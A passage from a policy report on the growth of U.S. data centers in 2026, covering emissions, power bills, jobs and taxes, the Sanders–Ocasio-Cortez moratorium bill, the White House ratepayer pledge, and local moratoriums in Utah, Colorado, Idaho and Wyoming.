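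Microsoft's reported emissions depend heavily on accounting rules. They rose 25 percent in its 2025 fiscal year, and electricity's share of them went from 2 to 13 percent, according to Trellis' *Microsoft adjusts climate agenda as emissions leap*. Emissions from electricity therefore grew about eightfold, although the company used only 24 percent more power. Trellis attributed this partly to Microsoft's decision to stop counting certain renewable certificates, which a company can buy without causing anyone to build a new wind or solar farm.

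Emissions also rose by 16 percent at Amazon and 18 percent at Google, according to *Microsoft’s AI expansion boosts carbon emissions 25% despite renewable progress*. So the companies' clean power purchases are not keeping up with their growth.

There is good evidence that data centers are raising electricity demand quickly and that fossil fuels supply about half of their power. Data centers are still a small source of national emissions. The emissions they add by 2030 will depend largely on how many gas plants developers build for them and on whether clean power contracts pay for plants that nobody would otherwise have built.

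### Power bills

A data center can raise other customers' bills by pushing up the price of power. When demand grows, grid operators turn to more expensive power plants, and every utility buying in that market pays more. The local utility may also need new power lines and substations. Unless regulators make the data center pay for them, the utility spreads the cost over all its customers, who keep paying even if the data center closes early or never opens.

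A data center can also lower bills. If a utility already has spare capacity, a large new customer helps pay for it, which leaves a smaller share of the cost for everyone else.

The most direct evidence on power bills comes from a 2026 study by Ryu and Hiatt, which Hiatt presented in Utah. In the year after a data center opened, wholesale electricity prices in the affected zone rose by about $3.44 per megawatt-hour. That would add roughly $3 to the monthly bill of a household using 900 kWh a month, if the utility passed on the full increase.

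The effect on actual household rates was smaller. When a utility's data center capacity doubled, residential prices rose by 0.65 percent, adding about 90 cents to a monthly bill. Ryu and Hiatt found no significant effect for investor-owned utilities, which serve 68 percent of the population. The increases were concentrated among cooperatives and city-owned utilities, which are often small.

The first data center affects a small utility's rates the most. The study's formula implies that going from no data centers to 100 MW would raise residential rates by about 2.8 percent at a cooperative and 4.2 percent at a city-owned utility, or around $4 and $6 on a $150 monthly bill.

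In their June letter, the environmental groups blamed data centers for much of a 31 percent rise in residential electricity prices between 2020 and 2025. Ryu and Hiatt's results don't support that claim. U.S. data centers used nearly three times as much electricity in 2024 as in 2017, which is about one and a half doublings. At their estimate of 0.65 percent per doubling, that growth would explain a price increase of only about 1 percent.

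But past prices may not be a good guide to future ones. Utilities recover the cost of new equipment over many years, and most of the data centers in the 2030 forecasts don't exist yet. The independent market monitor for PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and much of the surrounding region, urged regulators to block new data centers indefinitely to protect existing customers.

Some states have tried to keep the costs from reaching households. Utah's 2025 law makes customers with loads of 100 MW or more pay for the upgrades they require, and Texas makes those with loads of 75 MW or more pay for their grid connections. It is often hard to tell whether such rules work. Hiatt reports that a Harvard review of 40 regulatory proceedings found that utilities' special contracts with data centers were routinely confidential.

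So far, data centers have had little effect on most households' power bills, and little evidence supports the claim that they caused most of the recent increase. The risk of larger increases is real, especially for customers of small utilities and in regions where demand is growing faster than supply.

### Jobs and taxes

Building a data center takes many more workers than running one. QTS says its campus in Eagle Mountain, Utah, will create more than 2,000 construction jobs and more than 100 permanent ones, according to Hiatt. A project in Duchesne County is expected to employ 1,000 construction workers at its peak and 200 permanent employees.

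The Gardner Policy Institute forecasts 21,000 to 39,000 construction jobs at data centers due to open nationwide by 2030, and then 42,000 to 67,000 permanent ones. The permanent total is higher because those jobs add up as each site opens, while construction crews move on. Across 700 data centers, that is an average of 60 to 95 permanent jobs each.

The 400 permanent jobs promised in Mason County look optimistic by this standard. The first phase is a single 396 MW building, which would mean about one job per megawatt. QTS's 650 MW project under construction in Utah would have one job for every 6.5 MW if all 100 permanent jobs are at that site. Meta's figure for Mason County may include contractors or jobs in later buildings.

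Developers also have little reason to exceed what a state requires. In Illinois, 22 of 27 subsidized data centers reported creating exactly 20 jobs, the minimum for the state's tax break, though some may have created more and stopped counting at 20.

The median data center technician earns about $54,000 nationally and $49,000 in Utah, while the median electrical engineer at a data center earns about $147,000 nationally. The average pay of $80,000 promised in Mason County would require a fair number of highly paid specialists, who may have to move to the area.

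Developers have a better case on local taxes. A data center contains billions of dollars of equipment, which many counties can tax, and its small staff puts few children in the schools. The usual example is Loudoun County, Virginia, where data centers have brought in as much as $890 million in taxes in a single year, but few other counties have nearly as many data centers. Mason County and its schools will receive about $17 million a year from Meta, after giving up roughly three times that much in taxes.

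States often lose revenue on the same project, mostly by exempting equipment from sales tax. At least ten states give up more than $100 million a year, according to Hiatt. Virginia, Ohio and Georgia each give up more than $1 billion, and Texas gives up $3.3 billion.

Several legislatures have started to doubt that tax breaks for data centers are worthwhile. Arizona, Illinois and Ohio paused theirs in 2026, and Minnesota reduced its own. From May 2027, a Utah law will allow local incentives for large data centers only in designated zones. Colorado offers no state incentive, yet a developer was interested in building up to 2,000 MW in Logan County. That suggests land and power can matter more than taxes, although the developer never filed an application.

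Data centers create thousands of construction jobs and can bring in a great deal of local tax revenue, unless the county waives it. Claims about permanent jobs are much weaker. A county that waives most of its property tax in exchange for jobs is giving up more than it gains.

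## What the Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill says and how it differs from local pauses

The Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill would stop data center construction in every state at once, including on projects already under way, with no end date. Its sponsors mainly want to slow AI development. Little of the bill concerns water, power bills or local jobs, which dominate county debates about data centers.

### Which data centers the bill covers

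The U.S. Senate text treats everything on connected land under common ownership or control as one data center. A developer therefore couldn't avoid the halt by dividing a campus into 15 MW buildings. The site counts as an "artificial intelligence data center" if it meets either of these tests:

- Its operators develop or run AI models there "at scale".
- Its peak load exceeds 20 MW, and it has either liquid cooling for its hardware or equipment that can deliver at least 20 kilowatts (kW) to a single server rack.

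A server rack is a cabinet of computers, and 20 kW is the average power draw of about 16 homes. Racks full of AI chips often need at least that much power, and many need liquid cooling. The power and equipment test would cover most large AI sites without requiring proof of what the computers are doing.

News reports often give only the 20 MW figure, which can make the bill seem either broader or narrower than it is. For example, the bill would cover a data center built for engineering simulations, with 800 racks that draw 25 kW each, even if it never ran an AI model. The racks would need 20 MW, and cooling and other equipment would bring the total to 24 MW.

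Suppose a bank builds a data center for its records and email, with 3,000 air-cooled racks that draw 8 kW each. The racks need 24 MW and the other equipment needs 6 MW, for a total of 30 MW. This site is larger, but the bill wouldn't cover it because it has no liquid cooling and no rack near 20 kW. Larimer County's draft rules, which are based only on power, would ban it.

But installing one 20 kW rack might bring the bank's whole site under the bill, because the text refers to "a single server rack".

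The phrase "at scale" is harder to apply. The bill doesn't define it, set a minimum size or tell an agency to do either. A 5 MW building that runs a chatbot for millions of people would probably qualify, while a few servers in a university laboratory probably wouldn't. The bill has no exemptions for hospitals, government agencies or the military.

### What would stop

From the day the bill became law, data center construction and upgrades could not "commence or proceed". Work on half-finished buildings would have to stop, whatever permits the developer held. Existing data centers could keep running, but the bill doesn't define which changes to them count as upgrades. Replacing old servers with faster ones might count, while fixing a broken pump presumably wouldn't.

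The bill names existing data centers as well as new ones, but the sponsors' summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), is less clear. It describes a halt on the construction or upgrading of "all new AI data center projects".

A county pause usually works at an earlier stage, by stopping applications and permits. The federal bill doesn't mention applications, so a county could keep holding hearings and rezoning land during the halt. In Mason County, the May rezoning would stand, but Meta couldn't build its 396 MW first phase.

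The bill offers no compensation, and developers would probably sue. The Supreme Court's *Tahoe-Sierra* decision allows temporary freezes in some circumstances, but it concerned a 32-month freeze, and the bill's halt could last much longer. A company with a half-finished building also has a stronger argument than an owner of empty land that it relied on the old rules.

### The conditions for ending the halt

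Before construction could resume, Congress would have to enact one or more laws to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, so that they are safe and effective and don't threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity"
- workers share in the economic gains from AI, through policies that prevent job losses and spread the companies' wealth
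- new or upgraded AI data centers don't raise consumers' utility bills
- they don't worsen climate change or harm the environment
- affected communities can approve or reject them
- they receive no government subsidy
- they create union jobs, with prevailing wages, apprenticeships and project labor agreements

One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium, which would otherwise continue even if Congress met every other condition.

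Some of the conditions are nearly impossible to meet if taken literally. Ryu and Hiatt found that wholesale power prices rose after a data center opened, and fossil fuels supply about half of the electricity that large data centers use. To ensure that bills don't rise and climate harm doesn't increase, a law would have to require new clean power for every site from the day it opens.

Congress could end the halt even if none of the conditions had been met, because one Congress can't stop a later one from changing the law. Repeal would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. That makes the halt much harder to end than a county pause, which expires unless the commissioners extend it.

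### Community power to approve or reject

The condition on community approval matters most to local opponents, because local governments in West Virginia and most Texas counties currently have no power to withhold that approval. Congress could change this by requiring local consent before a developer gets federal approval to build.

But the bill doesn't specify who belongs to an affected community or how the community would decide. In Mason County, the elected fiscal court approved the rezoning while residents petitioned for a moratorium. If the fiscal court's vote counted as the community's decision, the condition would have changed nothing there. A referendum might have produced a different result.

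The boundaries are just as uncertain. Spokane County, Washington, and Kootenai County, Idaho, share a drinking-water aquifer, so Spokane County residents could reasonably ask for a say in a data center on the Idaho side. Customers of a shared electric utility could make a similar case. A broad definition would give many communities a veto over one project, while a narrow one would add little to the rezoning power that most counties already have.

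The ban on subsidies would also affect counties directly. Mason County's 40-year tax break for Meta would probably count as a subsidy, although the bill doesn't define the term. If it does, the county could no longer offer such a deal for buildings finished after the halt.

### Public reports

The bill would require the Secretary of Energy to publish a report every three months on each AI data center. The reports would cover:

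- energy use, water use and greenhouse gas emissions
- air quality at the site boundary, noise, wastewater, waste heat and cooling chemicals
- temporary and permanent jobs, wages and benefits
- the financing behind the site, and its agreements on land, utilities and dealings with governments

The quarterly reporting requirement is the part of the bill that best fits local complaints about secrecy. Figures for each site would let a county check a developer's promises against its record elsewhere. The requirement has no end date, so it would presumably continue after construction resumed.

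Under the bill, each report must include a certification that the data center has used no federal, state or local subsidy. Many existing data centers couldn't truthfully certify this, since about 40 states offer incentives, and the bill doesn't say what would happen to them.

### The export ban

The Secretary of Commerce would also have to ban exports of computing hardware for AI use to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the halt. The sponsors' summary describes the hardware as "advanced AI chips and computing hardware", but the bill more broadly covers any product that contains an integrated circuit, including networking equipment and data storage, if the buyer intends to use it in an AI data center or otherwise to train or run AI models at scale.

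Probably no country would qualify at first. A country would need government approval of AI products, protection against AI job losses, community consent and strong labor standards, and even the United States doesn't have all of these. The ban would therefore cover close allies as well as China. It wouldn't automatically end when the construction halt ends, since each country would still have to adopt comparable laws.

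### What the bill leaves out

The bill sets no fine or prison term for a company that keeps building. The Secretary of Energy could inspect sites, issue subpoenas, demand written answers and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill doesn't specify which permits, and federal agencies don't normally issue building permits for private data centers. The government could presumably ask a court to stop construction, but the bill leaves the consequences of a violation unclear.

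The bill mentions state and local law only in its conditions on community approval and subsidies. Unlike some federal laws, it neither expressly overrides nor expressly preserves local rules. Local restrictions would probably survive, because a developer could obey both a county ban and a federal halt. But a county couldn't authorize construction that federal law forbids.

### Different reasons for a pause

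Bills in Congress often begin with findings, in which the sponsors explain why they think a law is necessary. The Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill has ten findings about the dangers of AI, nearly all of them statements by technology executives and other business leaders. Six are about automation or lost jobs. Others cover surveillance and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out".

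Only one of the ten is about a data center, Meta's site in Louisiana. According to that item, the site is the size of Manhattan and will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans. None of the ten mentions water, farmland or household power bills, which appear later among the conditions and reporting requirements.

Six more findings quote calls for AI regulation or a pause. Two of them match the bill poorly, because Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said they would support slowing down if other countries did too, while the bill would stop American construction without waiting for other countries.

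Kootenai's commissioners, by contrast, justified their pause with figures for water, electricity and traffic, while those in Logan and Larimer wanted to fill gaps in their land use codes. The two sets of concerns overlap a little. Commissioner Leslie Duncan told the Mountain West News Bureau that Kootenai residents also worried about technological overreach.

| | The bill | A typical county pause |
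|---|---|---|
| Area | The whole country | Unincorporated land in one county |
| Data centers covered | Those that run AI at scale, or exceed 20 MW and have high-power racks or liquid cooling | Usually all new ones, often without a definition |
| What stops | Construction and upgrades | Applications and permits |
| Projects with permits | Stop | Usually continue |
| Length | No end date | Often six months or a year, sometimes extended |
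| Purpose | To slow AI until Congress regulates it | To write local land use rules |
| How it ends | A new federal law that expressly ends it | It expires, or the board adopts rules and lifts it |

The bill is also a less direct tool than a county pause. Logan County paused data center permits to write rules for data centers. Congress would stop construction to gain time for rules on AI products and jobs. Meanwhile, companies could keep developing AI in the data centers they already had. The halt would limit how much computing power they could add, which would probably slow them down, but it wouldn't make existing AI safer or stop employers from using it.

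### The Senate and House versions

Bernie Sanders introduced S. 4214 on March 25, 2026, without cosponsors, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. His Senate office called the bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" and cited more than 100 local moratoriums as evidence of support, although other counts that month were much lower. *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Daly, 2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to advance and that most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea.

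Ocasio-Cortez introduced H.R. 9442, the companion to the U.S. Senate bill, on June 24. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and also to Foreign Affairs, presumably because of the export ban. The nine original cosponsors were all Democrats:

- André Carson of Indiana
- Steve Cohen of Tennessee
- Jesús "Chuy" García of Illinois
- Dan Goldman of New York
- Adelita Grijalva of Arizona
- Jim McGovern of Massachusetts
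- Terri Sewell of Alabama
- Rashida Tlaib of Michigan
- Bonnie Watson Coleman of New Jersey

LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026) lists five more Democrats who have since joined: Mark DeSaulnier and Maxine Waters of California, Shomari Figures of Alabama, LaMonica McIver of New Jersey and Kweisi Mfume of Maryland. No sponsor in either chamber represents Idaho, Colorado or Kentucky.

The House and Senate versions have the same findings, definitions, conditions and export ban. The House text repeats the Senate version's figure for Elon Musk's wealth "as of the date of introduction", although it was introduced three months later.

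Sanders's March announcement warned of AI products that threaten "the future of humanity". When the sponsors presented the bill again in June, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's House office replaced that phrase with "long-term economic and social stability", though the bill itself still refers to the future of humanity.

Cosponsors sometimes gave reasons closer to those of the counties. The announcement from Rep. Terri Sewell's office, *Rep. Sewell Cosponsors Legislation to Pause AI Data Center Construction* (2026), put data centers' demand for water and other public resources first and mentioned concerns in her Alabama district.

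Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, called for a national moratorium the day the bill was introduced in the House, but he was not among the cosponsors listed by LegiScan. In his remarks, in House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Pallone Calls for National AI Data Center Moratorium at Energy Subcommittee Markup* (2026), he cited the "political groundswell" against data centers. He called the eight energy bills the subcommittee was considering that day a useful first step but far too weak.

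### Local control

Duncan, whose own county had used a moratorium, opposes a national one. She told the news bureau that places differ and that cities and counties should adopt their own pauses and rules. She said a blanket law is "problematic" if it leaves no room for local control.

Her objection is strongest in counties that want a data center. Logan's commissioners wrote rules so that they could consider a project worth billions of dollars, but under the bill they couldn't let anyone build it. The bill would change less in Kootenai itself, where the county's ban above the aquifer would probably remain in force and a developer with a conditional use permit for an industrial zone would have to wait.

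Supporters can point to the condition that would give communities the final say, which is more local control than many counties have now, though it would come only after a halt of unknown length. Supporters can also argue that a county shouldn't decide alone when its neighbors share the aquifer or the power grid. This is a good reason for national or regional rules on water and electricity, but a weaker reason to stop a project that a county wants and that wouldn't affect anyone outside it.

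### Competition with China

Interior Secretary Doug Burgum compared a moratorium to waving a "surrender flag" to China. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed and said he refused to "help hand the lead in AI to China", Daly reported.

Sanders's office argued that the bill's export ban would stop a global race to eliminate jobs or build a dangerous AI, because other countries couldn't get American hardware without adopting safeguards. This might work on countries that depend on American chips and want to keep buying them. It would have much less effect on China, which makes some of its own chips and could decide that falling behind is riskier than going without American ones.

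The bill also has no provision for resuming construction if China keeps building. A halt of a few months might not matter much, since American companies would still have their existing data centers, but a halt of several years could greatly reduce the American lead. Someone who thinks advanced AI could escape human control may accept a smaller lead, but the bill doesn't require any agreement with China that would reduce the danger from Chinese AI.

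### Jobs and internet services

The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, argued that a moratorium would limit internet capacity, slow critical services and eliminate jobs, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

The bill would affect construction workers first, because it would stop work at sites already under way. Tens of thousands of construction jobs through 2030 could be affected, based on the Gardner Policy Institute's forecast, though the bill wouldn't cover every site. The permanent jobs in the same forecast would be delayed or never created.

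Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez weigh these losses against the jobs that AI could eliminate. One of their findings cites Ford chief executive Jim Farley's prediction that AI will eliminate half of U.S. white-collar jobs within a decade. If he is even partly right, AI could eliminate far more jobs than there are in data centers. But the halt would prevent those losses only if a shortage of computing power kept employers from automating, or if Congress used the time to pass protections for workers.

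The coalition's point about internet capacity depends on which data centers the bill's definition covers. Companies could still build ordinary data centers below 20 MW, and larger ones with low-power, air-cooled racks. But many large cloud data centers run AI alongside email, video and business software, so stopping their expansion would restrict those services too.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

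The Trump administration supports rapid data center construction and has offered companies a voluntary agreement on power costs. Seven companies signed it at the White House on March 4, 2026, three weeks before Sanders introduced his bill. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) lists them as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

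The text of the agreement, White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), contains five commitments. The companies promised to:

- build, bring or buy new power supplies for their data centers and pay the full cost
- pay for all the new power lines and other grid upgrades that the data centers require
- negotiate separate electricity rates and pay for the power and equipment even if they don't use them
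- hire and train local workers
- help keep the grid reliable, including by sharing backup generators during shortages when possible

These commitments address the main ways a data center can raise other people's bills. New supply keeps the price of power from rising with demand, and the promise to pay regardless of use protects households if a data center closes early. But if a data center opens two years before the power plant meant to supply it, other customers may pay higher market prices in the meantime.

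The larger problem is enforcement. The presidential proclamation *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (Federal Register, 2026) made the commitments national policy but set no penalty for breaking them, and it describes the rate negotiations as voluntary. Colman, Miller and Long (2026) reported in *Trump and AI leaders tout his ‘build your own power plant’ pledge* that energy market experts doubted the pledge would protect households. Trump said that the companies needed "some PR help" because people expect data centers to raise electricity prices. Sanders replied that voters need more than voluntary assurances, according to Daly.

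The White House added nearly 200 signers to its ratepayer protection pledge on July 23 (Merino, 2026, *Trump expands ratepayer protection pledge*). The pledge was still nonbinding (Moon, 2026, *More than 200 companies sign Trump's 'pledge' to protect consumers*). One new signer was the utility Duke Energy, and North Carolina's governor, Josh Stein, and attorney general, Jeff Jackson, responded by asking Duke to make its promise enforceable (McLaughlin, 2026, *NC leaders push Duke Energy*).

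State regulators can do this through utility contracts and rates. Michigan regulators approved exit fees and minimum charges for one utility's largest customers, which effectively make the promise to pay whether or not the company uses the power binding.

Congress has also considered binding rules. In September the House voted 417–3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act. The Center for Data Innovation's *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026) supported the principle that customers of 100 MW or more should pay for the upgrades they need, but called for the rule to cover factories and other large users too. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the act would only have required states to consider standards for dividing up the costs. Senate Democrats blocked it after their leader, Chuck Schumer, called it "toothless".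 *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026) reported that analysts at ClearView Energy Partners had expected the act mostly to reinforce changes that states were already making.

Edwards describes two stronger bills. The GRID Savings Act would make data centers of 150 MW or more pay their grid costs. The GRID Act, from Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal, would keep new data centers of 20 MW or more off the grid. These centers would need their own power source, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium* (2026).

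Either bill would do more to hold down household electricity costs than a voluntary pledge, without stopping construction. But the GRID Act could increase emissions, because developers who build their own power plants typically choose gas. Neither bill would address the dangers of AI itself, which are the main subject of the moratorium bill's findings.

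## Mountain West governments after the bill: new pauses and refusals to pause

At least 13 more local governments in the Mountain West paused data centers between late May and the end of November 2026, without waiting for Congress to choose among these bills. Eight were in Utah, where a huge project called Stratos alarmed residents of several counties. Cheyenne, Wyoming, refused to pause and annexed land for more data centers.

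### Stratos in Box Elder County

Stratos would cover 40,000 acres in western Box Elder County, about 14 times the area of Meta's site in Mason County, Kentucky. At full size it would draw 9,000 MW from gas plants on the site. That is far more than Utah's peak demand, Deseret News reported, and nearly ten times what the state's operating data centers draw now.

The developer is O'Leary Digital, which the celebrity businessman Kevin O'Leary founded with its chief executive, Paul Palandjian. Its partner is the Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA), a state agency that promotes economic development with a military element. MIDA approved the project unanimously. The three county commissioners also approved it unanimously on May 4, 2026, while protesters gathered outside.

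Commissioner Lee Perry later said the board had little power to refuse. The county had no rules for data centers and had never zoned large parts of its unincorporated land, according to KSL's *After Stratos controversy, Box Elder County leaders ban big data centers*.

Opponents tried to force a public vote on the commissioners' decision, an effort that required 5,422 signatures in 45 days. The county halted the effort, and the opponents sued. Their lawsuit was one of three over Stratos still pending in October, according to KSL's *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead*. People also filed more than 3,700 protests over the project's water, and the developer withdrew two water applications, Hiatt reports.

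Politicians who had supported the project began asking for a smaller one. State Senate President J. Stuart Adams, who chairs MIDA, called for a massive reduction. In early June the developers agreed to one, as Sandor reported in *O'Leary agrees to dramatically reduce Stratos Project data center footprint* (2026). Palandjian said in October that the first phase would be limited to 1,500 MW of generating capacity in response to feedback from Governor Spencer Cox, and that later phases would use other power sources as well as gas.

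But the long-term plan is still very large. A new water application filed on October 15 describes 11 clusters of data center buildings and 7,500 MW of gas plants, according to KSL's *Stratos Project water application reveals new details on massive data center*. If the plants ran at full power all year, they would emit about 26 million tons of carbon dioxide, roughly the lower of the two estimates given earlier for 403 existing hyperscale data centers combined. The application also lists 4,850 employees, or one for every 1.5 MW, which is about four times as many per megawatt as QTS expects in Eagle Mountain.

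The water figures are the most disputed. Palandjian promised that the finished project would consume less than 900,000 gallons a day on average, or about 1,000 acre-feet a year. That is about as much as 340 acres of alfalfa would consume, and the developers say the project would use less water than farming on the land has used. Divided by the output of 7,500 MW of gas plants, that limit is about 0.005 gallons per kWh, roughly a hundredth of the average for U.S. thermal power plants.

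Ben Abbott, an ecologist who runs the nonprofit Grow the Flow, said the application doesn't explain how the plants could run on so little water. He said they would have to use one-tenth to one-hundredth as much water per unit of power as the best plants do today. He may be overstating the gap, since some gas plants cool with air and consume hardly any water. But the application describes the plants as piston engines in one place and as combined-cycle turbines in another, so it is unclear what the developer would build.

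On June 10, the Box Elder County commissioners adopted a 180-day moratorium on new data centers that did not apply to Stratos. Tavss (2026), in *Box Elder County imposes 180-day moratorium on new data centers*, attributed the moratorium to months of outcry over Stratos. That month, Perry and fellow commissioner Boyd Bingham lost the Republican primary, partly because of the project.

On December 2, five days before the pause would have expired, the commissioners unanimously banned large data centers from unincorporated land. A data center is allowed there only if it needs less than 10 MW, consumes less than 10 acre-feet of water a year, follows new guidelines, and passes a county review. The power limit is a third of the one in Larimer County's draft. The commissioners also zoned the previously unzoned land, so a developer there must now go to the planning commission first.

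Stratos can still go ahead with up to 750 times the power that the new limit allows. Perry said he wished the county had "had a law like this in place years ago".

### Iron County

Iron County, in southwestern Utah, adopted the state's first data center moratorium on May 26, two weeks before Box Elder's. The pause also covered solar farms and power plants for data centers. The county was considering two large projects at the time, and the pause treated them differently.

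The developer of the Antelope Data Center near Cedar City had already filed a complete application when the pause began, and the planning commission unanimously approved the project nine days later, on June 4. Thurgood (2026), in *Iron County has approved a new data center near Cedar City*, noted that the decision followed months of debate, public hearings and impact studies. The pause delayed BrightNight's 1,500 MW project.

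County staff spent the summer drafting rules. The September draft would have capped water use, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *A Utah county wants tighter limits on data centers* (2026). The rules that commissioners adopted unanimously on October 26 have no cap. A data center that would use more than 50,000 gallons a day must instead submit a plan showing that it won't harm the aquifer, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *A southern Utah county was the first to hit pause* (2026).

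Antelope, which uses closed-loop cooling in its design, expects to use 10.8 acre-feet of water a year indoors once it is running, or about 9,600 gallons a day. Five such data centers could therefore open without any having to submit a plan. The rule would mainly affect sites with evaporative cooling.

The rules also treat data centers of 50 MW or more differently from smaller ones and require half a mile between a data center's power plant and homes, schools or hospitals. The distance for solar plants is 500 feet. After adopting the rules, the commissioners repealed the moratorium without debate, almost four weeks before it would have expired.

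Residents were still concerned about noise, air quality and water. Laurel Yellowhorse, chairperson of the Paiute Indian Tribe of Utah, said the county had not answered the tribe's letter about the ordinance and had skipped a legally required consultation. KSL's *Iron County approves zoning changes allowing large-scale developments amid tribal opposition* emphasized that the new zoning could allow large data centers, while the Tribune described the same vote as tightening the rules. Both are right, because the county had few rules before and the new ones don't limit a project's size.

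Brian Penny of the Iron County Rural Preservation Group doubted that the industry would need as much data center space in five to seven years as people expect. But he praised the commissioners for their "civil discourse" with residents.

### Other pauses in Utah

Six more Utah governments adopted pauses by the end of November, all subject to the state's 180-day limit.

| Place | Adopted in 2026 | Circumstances |
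|---|---|---|
| Cache County | June 23 | Stratos next door, and no definition of a data center in the county code |
| Logan City | June 30 | Pause also covers power plants |
| Grand County | July 7 | No application pending |
| Wayne County | July 21 | Pause also covers power plants for data centers, including nuclear ones |
| Clearfield | September | City studying whether data centers need special rules |
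| Salt Lake City | November | A proposed data center on the west side |

The first four come from Hiatt's list. Marchant's *As data centers weigh on Utahns’ minds, another county has hit pause* (2026) reported that Stratos inspired Cache County's pause, and Iron County Today's *Wayne County Halts Data Center Development for 180 Days* (2026) covered Wayne County's. The last two come from KSL's *Clearfield leaders OK 180-day moratorium on data center development* and *Salt Lake City passes 6-month pause on data centers, seeks future adjustments*.

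Salt Lake City had already tried a different approach in March, when it limited any high-water facility to 200,000 gallons a day. A data center of about 60 MW would use that much water at the average rate that large technology companies reported for 2024.

Other places decided on individual projects. Provo's council rejected a rezoning for a data center 7–0, while Duchesne County approved one called Nine Mile.

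### Utah's executive order and new laws

Governor Cox signed an executive order on May 29, three days after Iron County's vote. The order directs state agencies to judge large data centers by eight principles, according to Snell & Wilmer. Four are meant to protect the Great Salt Lake and other water, air quality, wildlife, and utility customers. The other four are rural growth, more energy capacity, "pro-human" AI, and meaningful public comment.

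Snell & Wilmer, which advises developers, describes the order as a checklist that a well-prepared company can use to its advantage. The firm doesn't mention any numerical limits.

Several state laws passed in 2026 are more specific:

- **Water reporting (HB 76):** Large data centers must tell the state how much water they will need 90 to 360 days before construction, then report their withdrawals every year. The law applies above 10,000 square feet and 75 acre-feet a year.
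- **Water rights (HB 60):** The state engineer, who rules on water applications, can no longer reject one because another use of the water would be more beneficial. Objections based on public welfare now count only if they concern pollution or scarcity of water.
- **Local incentives (HB 507):** Besides limiting local tax breaks to designated zones from May 2027, the law authorizes a county energy tax of up to 6 percent.

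The reporting law will let residents compare a developer's promises with its water use, and Palandjian has said Stratos will report under it. But HB 60 makes it harder to stop a project over water. Legislators also rejected a ban on nondisclosure agreements and a bill requiring data centers to report their energy use.

### Denver and Aurora

Denver's mayor announced a data center pause in February 2026, a month before Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill. A city council committee approved filing an ordinance on March 31, and the council scheduled a public hearing for May 18, according to *Colorado Moratoria*. By mid-June the city had a one-year moratorium.

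The city had no zoning rules specifically for data centers. Officials were concerned about water, energy, noise, air quality, costs for other utility customers, and effects on vulnerable communities. They planned to use the year to convene a working group and consider changing the zoning, building and energy codes.

Utah Public Radio reported that councilors apologized for having allowed a data center in a neighborhood that was already polluted. This was apparently the data center CoreSite was building on Race Street in north Denver. The proposed moratorium would not have stopped the first phase, which was already under construction, but CoreSite had no permits for later phases.

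By August, several other local governments in Colorado had also adopted pauses. In *Local governments in Colorado enact moratoriums on data centers*, Wilson (2026) attributed the pauses to environmental and health concerns.

The city council in Aurora, Denver's eastern neighbor, rejected a moratorium in late October while residents called out "shame" (Harford, 2026, *Aurora lawmakers reject data center moratorium amid resident calls of 'shame'*). Four weeks later, in late November, it adopted one that runs through September 2027 (Harford, 2026, *Aurora City Council passes data center moratorium through September 2027*). Mayor Mike Coffman said he was grateful that "the nightmare is over with".

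### Bannock County and Idaho's cooling law

Bannock County, in southeastern Idaho, adopted a 180-day emergency moratorium on July 30, according to *Bannock County Commissioners talk more about placing 180-day emergency pause* (Bodell, 2026). The county stopped accepting and reviewing data center applications for unincorporated land. Staff are using the time to write an ordinance that protects utility customers, natural resources and the power grid. The pause expires in late January 2027.

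The county's most controversial data center proposal is in the city of Pocatello, where the county's pause does not apply. Lex Developments wants to build a seven-building AI campus on a former industrial site known as Hoku. The city rejected the company's conditional use permit application for lack of detail, and the company went to court. Idaho Conservation League's *Bannock County Sets a 180-Day Data Center Moratorium* suggests that strong opposition to the project probably influenced the commissioners anyway. In late August the permit dispute was heading for a vote, Calder reported in *AI Arrival*.

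The league calls Bannock the first local government to adopt a moratorium, but Kootenai County adopted one more than a year earlier. According to the league, after Bannock paused large solar and wind projects for 180 days in 2023, the commissioners held hearings and work sessions to write rules, couldn't agree on any, and banned the projects permanently. They could do the same with data centers.

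In Idaho, Sandpoint's council told staff to define data centers so that it could ban them. Mountain Home, also in Idaho, adopted an emergency moratorium in October, according to Pace (2026) in *Mountain Home City Council passes emergency moratorium on data center projects*.

Since July 1, Idaho's House Bill 895 has also barred new data centers from using cooling that consumes water unless the water comes from a city or a water district. This protects aquifers from unplanned pumping because developers can't drill private wells for evaporative cooling. Evaporative cooling with city water can still strain a small town's system, but local officials can refuse to supply the water.

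### Cheyenne and the case for building

Cheyenne, the capital of Wyoming, has ten operating data centers, five under construction and nine in development (Jackson, *Data Center Critics Angry As Cheyenne Council OKs Another Data Center Annexation*, 2026). Councilman Larry Wolfe has said that developers may be considering as many as 70 projects in the area (Cowboy State Daily, *Cheyenne City Committee Won’t Support — Or Reject — Data Center Moratorium*, 2026).

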